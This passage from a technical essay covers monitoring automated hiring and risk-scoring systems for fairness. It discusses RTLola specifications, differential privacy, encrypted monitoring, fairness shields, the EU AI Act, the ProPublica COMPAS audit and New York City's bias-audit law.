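The records also lack data that a stronger fairness test would need: whether each decision was correct, without which nobody can compute error rates, and which content the platform reviewed and left alone. The platforms write the records themselves. Apps in different languages may break different rules, and software may recognise some violations more easily than others. A sensible next step would be to compare languages within one type of violation, as conditional statistical parity does with departments.

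Anyone repeating the analysis should start with the tool's repository, because the paper's appendix prints the COMPAS specification where the one for this analysis should be. The hiring specification could also serve as a model, with language in place of group, automation in place of hiring, and a window of one day. Whoever adapts it would have to decide how to count decisions that the database lists as partly automated. The appendix's specification for comparing platforms also needs correcting, because it creates an instance for each platform but never checks which platform a record came from. As written, it would give TikTok and eBay almost the same rates.

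### Fetching what the log leaves out

A log often lacks something the specification needs, such as the applicant's group. Somebody can add the column in advance, but a live monitor may have to look it up. RTLola's extension for external data queries lets a specification send a question to a database or web service while the monitor runs. The answer arrives later on an input stream. For the hiring example, it might look like this:

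```
import query
input applicant : Int64
input hired : Bool
input answer : (QueryId, String) as (answer_id, group)

output lookup := query("SELECT grp FROM people WHERE id = ?1",
                       with: applicant, into: answer)

output verdict(q)
  spawn with lookup
  eval when lookup == q with hired

output offer(g)
  spawn with group
  eval when group == g
    with if verdict(answer_id).hold(or: false) then 1.0 else 0.0
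```

When a decision arrives, `lookup` sends the query and returns a unique number for it. The monitor processes other events in the meantime, so answers may come back in a different order from the queries. The stream `verdict` stores each decision under its query number, and `offer` uses that number to match each answer to its decision.

Before the run starts, `query` checks that the database returns the type of data the specification expects. If a service can't provide type information, the specification's writer has to use `query_unchecked` and handle errors in the specification. A separate status stream reports whether each query finished or failed. *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* tested this on a drone flight with a weather service. The monitor warned when answers took longer than half a second, and it kept running when the connection failed completely.

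For fairness, missing answers are a bigger problem than slow ones. Suppose a company hires 50 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. The monitor looks up each applicant's group in the company's staff database, which is missing 25 of the 50 rejected applicants from group B. The monitor then computes a hiring rate of 50% for group A and 50/75, or 67%, for group B. A trigger that counts failed and empty lookups would reveal the problem, but it couldn't recover the missing applicants' groups.

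Lookups also return current data. If someone replays the 2013 COMPAS log and queries the number of prior convictions, the count will include offences from after the screening. Each query reveals to the outside service whose case the monitor is processing.

### How a published rate can reveal a person

Suppose a company publishes its hiring rate for disabled applicants every evening. On Monday the rate is 50%, from two hires in four decisions. On Tuesday one more disabled applicant gets a decision and the rate rises to 60%. Anyone who knows who that applicant was can tell that the company hired them, because a rejection would have lowered the rate to 40%.

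Random noise can hide the change, but a sliding window makes this harder. A decision stays in a 30-day window for 30 evenings, so it affects 30 published rates. If the company added a little fresh noise each evening, an observer could average the results and remove much of the noise.

Differential privacy makes the required protection precise. Take two logs, D and D′, that differ in a single event. For every set S of possible outputs, a differentially private monitor must satisfy

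P(output in S, given log D) ≤ e^τ × P(output in S, given log D′)

Smaller values of the privacy parameter τ give stronger protection. (Privacy papers call this parameter ε, but ε is already the fairness threshold here.) With τ = 1, changing one person's verdict makes any published result at most 2.7 times as likely.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random numbers from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero. How much noise the monitor needs depends on the sensitivity, the largest total change that one altered event can cause in everything published:

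standard deviation of the noise = √2 × sensitivity / τ

One verdict changes a total by at most 1. If the company publishes a 30-day total every day, the verdict affects 30 totals, so the sensitivity is 30.

### Where RTLola puts the noise

*Differentially Private Runtime Monitoring* (Finkbeiner and Scheerer, 2026) extends RTLola's tools to work out the sensitivity and add the noise automatically. The user marks which streams are public. The tool then traces how each private input can reach them through the dependency graph, and chooses where to add noise so that every path from a private input to a public output passes through exactly one noisy stream. Anything computed from the noisy values, including an alarm, is safe to publish. The tool can follow several placement rules, such as adding noise to the inputs or right after the first aggregation, and no rule is best for every specification.

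Placement makes a great difference. Suppose a company makes 100 decisions a day and publishes the number of hires in the last 30 days every evening, with τ = 1. If only the verdicts are secret, the noise in the published total is:

| Where the monitor adds noise | Standard deviation, in hires |
|---|---|
| to each of the 3,000 verdicts | 77 |
| to each published 30-day total | 42 |
| to the blocks of a tree | about 16 |
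| to each daily total, once | 8 |

The tree stores noisy totals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 days and reuses them. Each verdict belongs to one block of every size, so it affects five noisy numbers instead of 30. The monitor can compute any 30-day total by adding four to eight blocks. For example, days 1 to 30 consist of blocks of 16, 8, 4 and 2 days.

Finkbeiner and Scheerer compared the first three methods on simulated ratings. The methods differed little for small windows, but for large ones the tree gave much more accurate results than adding noise to the published values. They didn't test the method in the last row, which is better than the tree for a 30-day window because each verdict affects only one noisy number. A writer can implement it by defining a stream of daily totals, summing those over 30 days, and choosing the rule that adds noise right after the first aggregation. The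 tree is better when a window contains about a thousand pieces or more.

If the monitor adds fresh noise to every published value, a total over the whole history has unbounded sensitivity, because the first verdict affects all later totals. A tree solves this, but it needs larger and larger blocks as the run continues, and each block size uses up part of the privacy parameter. Finkbeiner and Scheerer give the k-th size a share of 6/(π²k²), the same series as in the union bound.

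The analysis more than doubled the time the tool needs to check a specification. But it took only 1.4 seconds for the slowest of seven examples, and it runs once, before monitoring starts.

### Buses at night and small groups near the threshold

As a case study, Finkbeiner and Scheerer built a service in which passengers rate how crowded their bus is on a scale from 1 to 10. The monitor publishes an hourly average for each line. They simulated a university line, a city line and a night line, and ran the monitor 1,500 times with τ = 1 to see how much the noise changed the results. During the day, when many people sent reports, the published averages were close to the true ones. At night, when there were fewer reports, the averages varied more but were still fairly close. The specification withholds an hourly average unless the noisy count of reports is above five.

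A fairness monitor has less room for error, because it compares a small group's rate with a fixed threshold. Suppose a company hires 400 of 1,000 applicants in group A (40%) and 16 of 50 in group B (32%). The gap is 0.08, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.1 should not raise an alarm. But if noise lowers group B's count by more than one hire, the gap exceeds the threshold.

If the company publishes one total per month and uses each verdict only once, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 hires. This noise causes a false alarm 18% of the time, and the monitor would miss a real gap of 0.12 equally often. If the company instead publishes a 30-day total every evening, using the best method in the table, the standard deviation is almost 8 hires, and the monitor would be in alarm on more than half of all evenings. An alarm could last for weeks, because each evening's total reuses 29 of the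 previous evening's 30 noisy daily totals.

With 50 decisions, chance alone gives group B's rate a standard deviation of 0.066. Adding the privacy noise raises this to 0.072 if the rate is published monthly and to about 0.17 if it is published daily. For small groups, publishing less often therefore protects privacy with little loss of accuracy. The error bounds for an alarm have to include the noise as well as the chance variation.

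These figures assume that the number of applicants from each group is public. If group membership is secret too, altering one event can change four totals (the hires and the decisions in both groups), so each total needs four times as much noise. The company can still keep an exact monitor for internal use, since Finkbeiner and Scheerer assume that the monitor is trustworthy and protect only its published output.

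The guarantee covers only a single event, not all of a person's events. Finkbeiner and Scheerer explain that it can hide one detour in someone's driving record, but not a daily commute. A COMPAS defendant has at least two events if they re-offend, and more if the court screens them again. Finkbeiner and Scheerer propose using one monitor to combine all of a person's events into a single event, then a second to add the noise. The per-person streams in the COMPAS specification already do most of this combining.

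The guarantee also protects only an event's contents, not its timing, so the analysis assumes that private data never determine whether a stream has a value. The filter `when group == g` breaks this assumption. The bus specification avoids the problem by giving every line's stream a value at each report, using zero when the report concerns another line. Fairness specifications would need the same change. FairMon's plots show exact rates, and Baumeister and colleagues list differential privacy as future work for the tool.

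### When the monitor belongs to an outsider

An organisation may not want to show its log to a regulator. It could run the monitor itself, but then the public would have to trust it to report the result truthfully. Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification*, use cryptography to let an outside monitor check encrypted data. In each round, which might last a day, the monitor learns only whether the data violate the specification.

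The method first turns the specification into a circuit of logic gates. Each round, the organisation encrypts the gates together with its data and sends them in a single message. The monitor can evaluate the encrypted circuit and learn the final yes or no, but it can't read the values used to reach it. Running counts carry over to the next round in encrypted form.

A second version also hides the specification from the organisation, which then can't tune its figures to pass the test. Henzinger and colleagues justify this with the Mid Staffordshire hospital scandal in England, in which managers pursued financial targets while patients suffered neglect.

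One of their experiments resembles a fairness check. A building has two types of employees, and the monitor must report a violation if fewer people of type A than of type B are inside. With the specification hidden, one round took about 19 seconds on a laptop. Demographic parity is somewhat harder because it compares rates. With h for hires and n for decisions, the circuit can avoid division by checking

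h_A × n_B − h_B × n_A > 0.1 × n_A × n_B

and the same with A and B exchanged. Multiplication takes many more gates than counting, so a round would probably take longer, but for a daily check even several minutes would do.

*Sharing The Secret* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) made the process much faster by dividing the monitor among several computers. To share the number 200, for example, the organisation could send 90, 150 and 216 to three computers. These add up to 456, and subtracting 256 gives 200, but no single number reveals anything about the secret. The computers can add such shares without combining them, but they must exchange messages to multiply or compare. On the same employee check, a round took between 0.07 and 0.18 seconds, even with 1,000 doors. In these experiments, the data stayed secret only if no two of the three computers pooled what they had. A regulator,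 a university and a civil rights group could run one each.

Both methods assume that everyone follows the protocol. They keep the data secret but don't check that the data are true, so a bank that wanted to hide discrimination could encrypt false figures. An outside monitor would need an independent way to check the inputs, such as comparing a random sample of decisions with the letters that applicants received. The yes-or-no result can also reveal information about individuals, because it has no noise. If the monitor ran after every decision and the result changed, an observer who knew who the latest applicant was could work out something about their verdict. Checking once a day or once a month makes that harder.

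## Responding to an alarm

A fairness alarm shows a gap between groups but not its cause, and a software fault is only one possibility. Problems with the data are worth ruling out first, because they are quick to check and would spoil every later comparison.

### Finding the cause

Take the hiring monitor with 30-day windows and a threshold of 0.1, and suppose each event also gives the job and the software's version. These streams are enough for the whole diagnosis:

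```
output verdicts @1d := hired.aggregate(over: 30d, using: count)
output labels @1d := group.aggregate(over: 30d, using: count)

output offer(g, j, v)
  spawn with (group, job, version)
  eval when group == g && job == j && version == v
    with if hired then 1.0 else 0.0

output cases(g, j, v)
  spawn with (group, job, version)
  eval @Global(1d)
    with offer(g, j, v).aggregate(over: 30d, using: count)

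output rate(g, j, v)
  spawn with (group, job, version)
  eval @Global(1d)
    with offer(g, j, v).aggregate(over: 30d, using: avg).defaults(to: 0.0)
```

| Question, in order | Where to look | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Is the feed complete? | `verdicts` and `labels` | The counts differ, or both fall short of the personnel department's own total |
| Is one group too small? | `cases`, added up for each group | Too few decisions to rule out chance or the effect of a prior |
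| Has the mix of cases changed? | `cases`, for each group and job | One group's applications have moved to another job |
| Does the gap survive within each job? | `rate`, compared within a job | The groups' rates still differ |
| Has the system changed? | `rate`, for each version | The gap appears only under the new version |

A decision that arrives without a group increases the `verdicts` count but not the `labels` count, and is left out of every group's rate. If a branch office's whole feed fails, both counts fall, so the loss can only be detected by comparing them with a total from an outside source.

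The later checks can separate causes that look identical in the overall rates. Suppose the company hired 38% of both groups in October. In November it again hired 38% of group A but only 27.5% of group B, which sets off the alarm. Here are two ways this could have happened:

| | Sales | Engineering | Both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A in both months, group B in October | 300 of 600 (50%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 380 of 1,000 |
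| Group B in November, if the mix changed | 125 of 250 (50%) | 150 of 750 (20%) | 275 of 1,000 |
| Group B in November, if the software changed | 195 of 600 (32.5%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 275 of 1,000 |

If the mix of applicants changed, the software treats both groups alike within each job. The company should still ask why members of group B stopped applying for sales jobs, since a new advert may have put them off.

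If the mix stayed the same, the gap in sales hiring is 17.5 percentage points and needs another explanation. Suppose version 7 hired 150 of 300 sales applicants from group B and version 8 hired only 45 of 300, while both hired half of those from group A. The update is then the likely cause. If both versions show the same gap, a manager may have moved the cut-off score, or this month's applicants may differ in experience.

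These streams have to be in the specification before the alarm. An RTLola monitor keeps only the data its streams need, so a stream added afterwards starts with no history. The alternative is to keep the log and replay it offline.

### Reviewing, suspending and retraining

Reviewing recent decisions by hand can help the people affected soonest, but group rates don't show which decisions to reopen. Baum, Biewer and colleagues (2024), in *Taming the AI Monster*, describe a monitor that checks one person at a time. Their example is an invented university whose software scores PhD applicants on their last university's ranking, their grades and a test result. For each applicant, the monitor makes up similar applicants, runs them through the software and looks for one with a very different score:

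fairness score = f(distance between the two applicants) − distance between their scores

Here f gives the largest score difference allowed between two applicants that far apart. If the limit is 5 points and the scores differ by 15, the fairness score is −10, and a negative value means unfair treatment.

The search changes the made-up applicant at random and keeps changes that lower the fairness score. To avoid getting stuck, it occasionally accepts a change that raises the score. A negative result proves that the software broke the chosen rule, but a positive result doesn't prove that the software followed it, because the search may have run out of time before finding a counterexample.

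In the example, the monitor flags three of 4,096 applicants. One of them, Alexa, faces rejection, while a made-up applicant with the same grades and test result gets through. The only difference is that the made-up applicant's university ranks one place lower. The employee in charge discovers that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour. The employee also finds that another flagged applicant, John, has too high a score, and rejects him.

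The university is invented, but the search method has been applied to real data. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) used it to look for driving patterns that are close to an official emissions test but would make a diesel car emit far more nitrogen oxide. The paper reports such a pattern for an Audi A6, with predicted emissions of 182 mg/km, compared with an estimated 86 mg/km in the official test. Nobody had yet confirmed the prediction by driving the car.

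The individual monitor needs more access than a group monitor because it has to run invented cases through the software. Somebody also has to define the distances and f, and Baum and colleagues consider how to choose suitable ones an open research problem. The method finds only unfairness that arises inside the system, so it would miss biased input data or a biased reading of the scores. It can also pass a system with a large gap between groups.

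If the monitor flags many people, or a few cases that form a worrying pattern, Baum and colleagues recommend suspending the system until somebody has explained the flags. If the problem affects only some uses, restricting those may be enough. In the hiring example, the company could return to version 7. If staff take over the decisions instead, the group monitor should keep running, since people can be biased too and the monitor needs only their verdicts.

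Retraining takes longer and helps only if the cause is in the model or its training data. A model trained on the same biased decisions may well reproduce the gap. The new model should get its own version number so that the monitor can evaluate it separately from the old one.

### Overriding decisions automatically

A program could also correct the gap directly by changing decisions, but this becomes slow after many decisions. In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Cano and colleagues prove that decision number t can move an average over all decisions so far by at most 1/t.

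Suppose a company has hired 350 of 1,000 applicants from group B and steadily hires half of group A. To reduce the gap in hiring rates to 0.1, it would have to hire all of the next 84 applicants from group B. After 10,000 group B applicants at the same rates, it would have to hire all of the next 834. A correction therefore has to start early or apply to a limited period.

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a program, called a fairness shield, that makes the final decision in each case. The shield reads the person's group, the software's recommendation and the cost of overriding it. It must minimize the expected cost while keeping the gap within ε after a fixed number of decisions, called the horizon.

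The shield's designer works backwards from the end. A finished sequence has cost 0 if its gap is within ε, and infinite cost otherwise. At any earlier point, the expected cost v is

v = sum over possible next cases x of P(x) × min(v after following the recommendation, cost of overriding + v after overriding)

Suppose the horizon is ten decisions and ε = 0.1. After nine decisions, the company has hired three of five applicants from group A and two of four from group B. The last applicant is from group B, and the software recommends rejection. Rejecting would leave a gap of 20 points, which carries an infinite penalty. Hiring closes the gap and carries only the penalty for one override, so the shield hires. Earlier in the sequence, the shield compares the penalty for overriding now with the chance of needing an override with a higher penalty later.

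Demographic parity depends only on the number of applicants and the number of hires in each of the two groups. The calculation can therefore treat all decision sequences with the same four counts as one, and a shield for 100 decisions took about a second to compute.

The method assumes two groups, a known horizon and a known, unchanging distribution of cases. If the estimated distribution is wrong, the fairness guarantee still holds, but the overrides may interfere with decisions more than necessary. Equal opportunity also requires learning each person's true outcome after the decision, which a bank can't do for people it refuses.

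Cano and colleagues tested shields on models trained on four datasets, including COMPAS. Without a shield, the gap at the horizon exceeded the limit in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity. The shields kept the gap within the limit in every case. At ε = 0.1, the loss in accuracy was mostly below 3% for demographic parity, but ranged from about 2% to 60% for equal opportunity.

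The absolute guarantee probably explains some of that loss. Suppose the first 99 applicants all come from group A and the company hires about half of them. If the last applicant is from group B, that group's rate will be 0% or 100%, and the gap will be about 50 percentage points whatever the shield does. To prevent this, the shield has to hire or reject nearly everyone in group A while group B is absent. Equal opportunity makes planning even harder, because the shield must decide before it is known whether the person counts towards the rate.

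Decisions that are fair in each period can also be unfair overall. Suppose a company rejects all its applicants one year, one from group A and 99 from group B. The next year it hires everyone, 99 from group A and one from group B. The gap in hiring rates is zero each year, but over both years the company has hired 99% of group A and 1% of group B. Cano and colleagues therefore recompute the shield at the start of each period, taking earlier decisions into account. This kept every test run fair over ten periods. For demographic parity, reusing the same shield kept 96% of runs fair.

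### Is it fair to override by group?

A shield may select one of two equally qualified applicants because that person's group has fallen behind. Baum and colleagues count different treatment of similar cases as discrimination unless it is justified, and courts may see it the same way. In Kalanke (1995), the EU's Court of Justice ruled against automatically giving women priority over equally qualified men. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests.

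Some overrides would also correct gaps that arose only by chance, because small samples often show a gap above 0.1 even when the process favours neither group. The shield would then change people's results because of their group.

One reply is that leaving the decisions alone isn't neutral either if the software already disadvantages a group. The shield can also concentrate on borderline applicants by assigning a small penalty to overriding their decisions. Cano and colleagues suggest this, although their experiments used the same penalty for every override. Gentler corrections, such as flipping a decision only with a small probability, still depend on the person's group.

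Cano and colleagues also propose a shield that adjusts the software's recommendations before a human expert decides. The expert can then still consider the justifying reasons that Baum and colleagues say a tool can't judge automatically. The expert would need to see both the original and adjusted recommendations to know what the shield had changed and why.

A shield is easier to justify when the task itself gives a reason to count the members of each group. Cano and colleagues give the example of a customer service team in a bilingual country, which needs enough speakers of both languages. For ordinary hiring, finding and fixing the cause seems fairer and legally safer.

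### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets special duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, from deployers, who use it.

| Article | Who | Main duty | How a monitor could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Show the overseer current rates and alarms |
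| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to competent, trained people with authority to act; watch the system; suspend it and report if it appears to endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Provide evidence for a decision to suspend |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that it still complies | Keep a continuous record of group rates |

Baumeister and colleagues present runtime monitoring as a way to establish the oversight the Act requires, but the Act doesn't prescribe this technique or specify how large a gap is acceptable. Baum and colleagues argue that tools like their own are legally required if nothing else can ensure effective oversight, a condition that will often be hard to prove. A monitor also can't supply trained staff or give them the authority to stop the system. *Better together*, an article on oversight and fairness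 in the Act, concludes that the law only partly turns its aims for human oversight into workable rules.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) brought it into force on 27 July 2026. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

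White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 72 is outside that chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect yet. The rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the requirements that providers must check, are in the delayed chapter. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

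Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system on the market before the new dates falls under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private company could therefore keep using old hiring software indefinitely without taking on the new duties. If retraining after an alarm counts as a significant change, the rule may discourage companies from making repairs.

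The 2026 amendments also make it easier to collect the group data that a monitor needs. A new Article 4a lets deployers as well as providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data won't work, and they must restrict access and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A hiring monitor can discard each label after updating its counts, but a monitor that tracks re-offending within two years must keep it much longer. The article also bars passing the data to other parties, which makes it hard for an outside watchdog to rely on this permission.

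## How monitoring compares with offline audits

An offline audit examines a fixed set of records or test inputs once, whereas monitoring follows decisions as they happen. Cano and colleagues describe offline auditing as the traditional way to study fairness and point out that it assumes people's behaviour and the data stay stable over time. However, an auditor can spend months on one dataset, add information from other sources and try several kinds of analysis.

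### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

The best-known fairness audit is ProPublica's study of COMPAS, published in May 2016. The journalists combined the county's scores with about 80,000 criminal records downloaded from the court clerk's website. They matched each score to a criminal case from within 30 days of the screening and dropped the scores without a match. They defined re-offending as a new misdemeanour or felony within two years, which is the outcome the score predicts according to Northpointe's own guide.

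The central analysis is a simple count, with scores of 5 and up as higher risk:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not re-offend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not re-offend, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| Re-offended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Re-offended, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |

These counts give the false positive rates mentioned earlier, 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Mistaken low scores were more common among white re-offenders (48%) than Black re-offenders (28%).

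These counts don't show whether something other than race, such as age or criminal record, explains the difference. ProPublica therefore also fitted a logistic regression, a formula that estimates the chance of a higher-risk score from race, age, sex, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person went on to re-offend. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not re-offend, the published coefficients give an 18% chance of a higher-risk score. For a Black man with the same details the chance is 26%, which is 45% higher. A monitor that only counts can't make this adjustment without splitting the groups into very small subgroups.

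The same table is consistent with Northpointe's reply that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. Among defendants with such a score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants re-offended. Northpointe also objected that the journalists had not reported overall accuracy by race. From the table, COMPAS's predictions were correct for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants. But Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* reports that the company declined to share its calculations, which it called proprietary. Outsiders therefore couldn't change one answer on a questionnaire and see how the score changed.

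Toolkits now automate much of the counting. Aequitas, an open-source toolkit from the University of Chicago, reads a table with one row per person, containing the prediction, the outcome and attributes such as race. It compares each group's error rates with those of a reference group. FairTest, one of the earlier testing tools that Baumeister and colleagues list, also searches for subgroups with especially large differences. Both tools start from a finished table, so someone must first turn the raw records into cases, and any mistake at that stage carries over into the results.

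### The misapplied two-year cutoff

The 998 surplus re-offenders described earlier came from a mistake of this kind. ProPublica's program kept anyone who had two full years of data or had re-offended within two years. It therefore kept people screened less than two years before the court records ended on 1 April 2016 only if they had re-offended.

Barenstein found the error in 2019 by plotting the number of people screened each week, with separate graphs for re-offenders and everyone else. The graph for re-offenders continued past 1 April 2014, while the other stopped.

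The false positive rates held up after the correction, and so did the journalists' main finding, but the figures Northpointe relied on changed. Among defendants with a higher-risk score, the score was wrong for 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants in the original data, and for 45% and 51% in the corrected data. Northpointe had analysed the same files for its reply without noticing the problem, as had two criminal justice academics and a court administrator for a separate rejoinder.

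A fixed 730-day lifetime for every case would have prevented this error. In the 2025 RTLola specification, the monitor determines on day 730 whether to count a case, even if the defendant re-offended earlier. Someone screened on 1 June 2014 had reached only day 670 when the court records ended, so the monitor would have excluded that person either way. Its re-offending rate would have been close to Barenstein's corrected 36%, but not identical, because the monitor's 730 days include days in custody.

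An offline analysis can provide the same protection, which comes from applying the same rule to everyone. One line of code that dropped everyone screened after 1 April 2014 would have been enough. A monitor that counts re-offences as they arrive, like the shorter 2026 specification, lacks this protection.

The audit also made the error easier to find, because the journalists had published their data. An economist with no connection to them found it three years later. The 2025 monitor deletes each case after counting it, so nobody could have drawn the two graphs from its totals. An organisation that runs a monitor should therefore keep the underlying log for as long as privacy law permits.

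### New York City's yearly audits

ProPublica chose which system to audit and did not need permission, whereas New York City requires employers to have their own hiring tools audited. The city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

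The audit's main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives an example with 100 men and 100 women. If 50 men and 40 women advance, the men's impact ratio is 1 and the women's is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Employers usually compare the result with 0.8, the figure in the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so a company that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has still complied.

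A single ratio can look more precise than it is. With 100 people in each group, an observed ratio of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 1.09.

If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. This measure can miss disparities in who is later selected. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.25. A monitor that reads the interview decisions would detect this disparity.

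Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits, all they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They object to missing demographic data, unclear pooling of data and problematic uses of test data. Missing data alone can change the result. Suppose 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women advance, which gives a ratio of women's rate to men's of 0.9, and another 200 applicants haven't stated their sex. If 60 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women among them advanced, the true rates are 52% for men and 39% for women, and the ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools could fall below 0.8 once they accounted for applicants with missing data.

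### Who complies, and who checks

Few employers publish an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can use the same software, and only the one that gives the score more weight needs an audit. Because employers judge this for themselves, an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is outside its scope. *Null Compliance* calls this situation "null compliance."

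The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department.

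The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to train staff, route complaints properly and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting also expects stricter enforcement, although both firms sell help with compliance and so have a reason to stress the risk.

The department has gained funding, staff and a new research and analytics division, and it counts algorithmic decision-making among its priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. More staff should help with poor audits, but will help less with missing ones unless the department also examines employers' claims that their tools fall outside the law.

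### The two methods side by side

| | Offline audit | RTLola monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before detection | Until the next audit, plus the time it takes | Often days or weeks for decisions; longer if outcomes matter |
| Sample size | All the records for the chosen period | Small at first, and always limited in a window |
| True outcomes | The auditor can collect them afterwards | They have to arrive in the event feed |
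| Control over inputs | The auditor can select records or invent cases | None, because it reads the cases that occur |
| Counterfactual cases | Possible with access to the system | Not possible from group rates alone |
| Statistical guarantee | A narrow error bound for one planned test | A wider bound that allows for repeated checks |
| Cost | Expert work for every audit | Setting up the feed, then handling alarms |
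| Control of the data | Whoever selects the dataset | Whoever produces the feed |

A monitor gains the most time over an offline audit when it measures decisions, because it can count them immediately. For COMPAS, both methods had to wait for re-offences, but the replayed monitor still raised its alarm around late January 2015, nearly 16 months before ProPublica published its analysis. This comparison slightly overstates the monitor's advantage, because the replay used court records that the journalists had already collected and matched.

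An auditor who waits until the end of the year can detect smaller gaps than a monitor that checks the same data every day. Suppose a company decides on ten applicants per group per day, or 3,650 per group a year, and hires 50% of group A and 46% of group B. Because of this 0.04 gap, 146 fewer people in group B get a job offer each year. With the tighter Hoeffding formula, a single test at the end of the year has an error margin of 0.032, so it will usually show that the gap isn't just chance. A monitor that checks every day needs a margin of 0.051, so it usually won't be able to rule out chance.

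Testing counterfactual cases requires access to the decision system. An auditor with access can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the results. ProPublica couldn't do this with COMPAS, and Local Law 144 doesn't require it. Most employers lease their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the vendor's system and training data. A monitor with access can also run invented cases, as the monitor for individual PhD applicants did.

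Computing costs are small for both methods, and most of the expense is people's time. Gerchick and colleagues report that six researchers spent hundreds of hours just finding the New York audits and putting them into a usable form. With a monitor, nobody has to repeat that work, but somebody has to keep the data feed running and investigate alarms, including false ones.

### One new gap, counted in people

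In the same example, the company has ten applicants per group per day and hires half of each group until an update cuts group B's hiring rate to 20%. Each day after that, three applicants in group B miss out on an offer they would have received under the old version.

The monitor uses a window of the last 200 decisions per group and a threshold of 0.1. With these settings, a new gap of 0.3 pushes the observed gap past the threshold after 67 decisions per group. The alarm comes after about a week, give or take a few days, when 21 people have lost an offer. If the company waits until it can rule out chance, using an error bound that covers a year of daily checks, the observed gap must reach 0.22. That takes about 15 days, by which time 45 people have lost an offer.

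The yearly audit covers each calendar year, and the auditor reports on 31 January. It flags an impact ratio below 0.8.

| Update goes live | Lost offers before the monitor's alarm | Impact ratio in that year's audit | First report with a ratio below 0.8 | Lost offers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | about 21 | 0.70 | next January | 645 |
| 1 October | about 21 | 0.85 | January a year later | 1,464 |

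An update that makes the system unfair on 1 October passes the first audit because the yearly ratio averages three unfair months with nine fair ones. In this example, any such update in roughly the last four months of the year would also pass. An auditor could avoid this problem by calculating the ratio separately for each month or software version instead of once for the whole year.

The monitor's advantage depends on staff acting on the alarm. A window of 200 will probably also cause a false alarm during the year, and if staff have learned to ignore alarms, they may not respond to the real one until the audit. If staff take three weeks to investigate and withdraw the update, another 63 people lose an offer, still far fewer than under the yearly audit.

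### Gaming an audit

A company that knows when the audit will happen can submit a fairer version of its model and use another one afterwards, or choose the records that make it look best. Gerchick and colleagues call the second method "discrimination-hacking", by analogy with researchers who try many analyses and report only the one that worked.

When samples are small, it is easy to choose records that will pass an audit. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 38% of women, a true impact ratio of 0.76. With 200 applicants of each sex per month, chance alone raises the observed ratio to 0.8 or more, enough to pass, in about one month in three. The probability that at least one month in a year passes is 99%, so a company that may choose which month is audited can almost certainly pass without altering any records.

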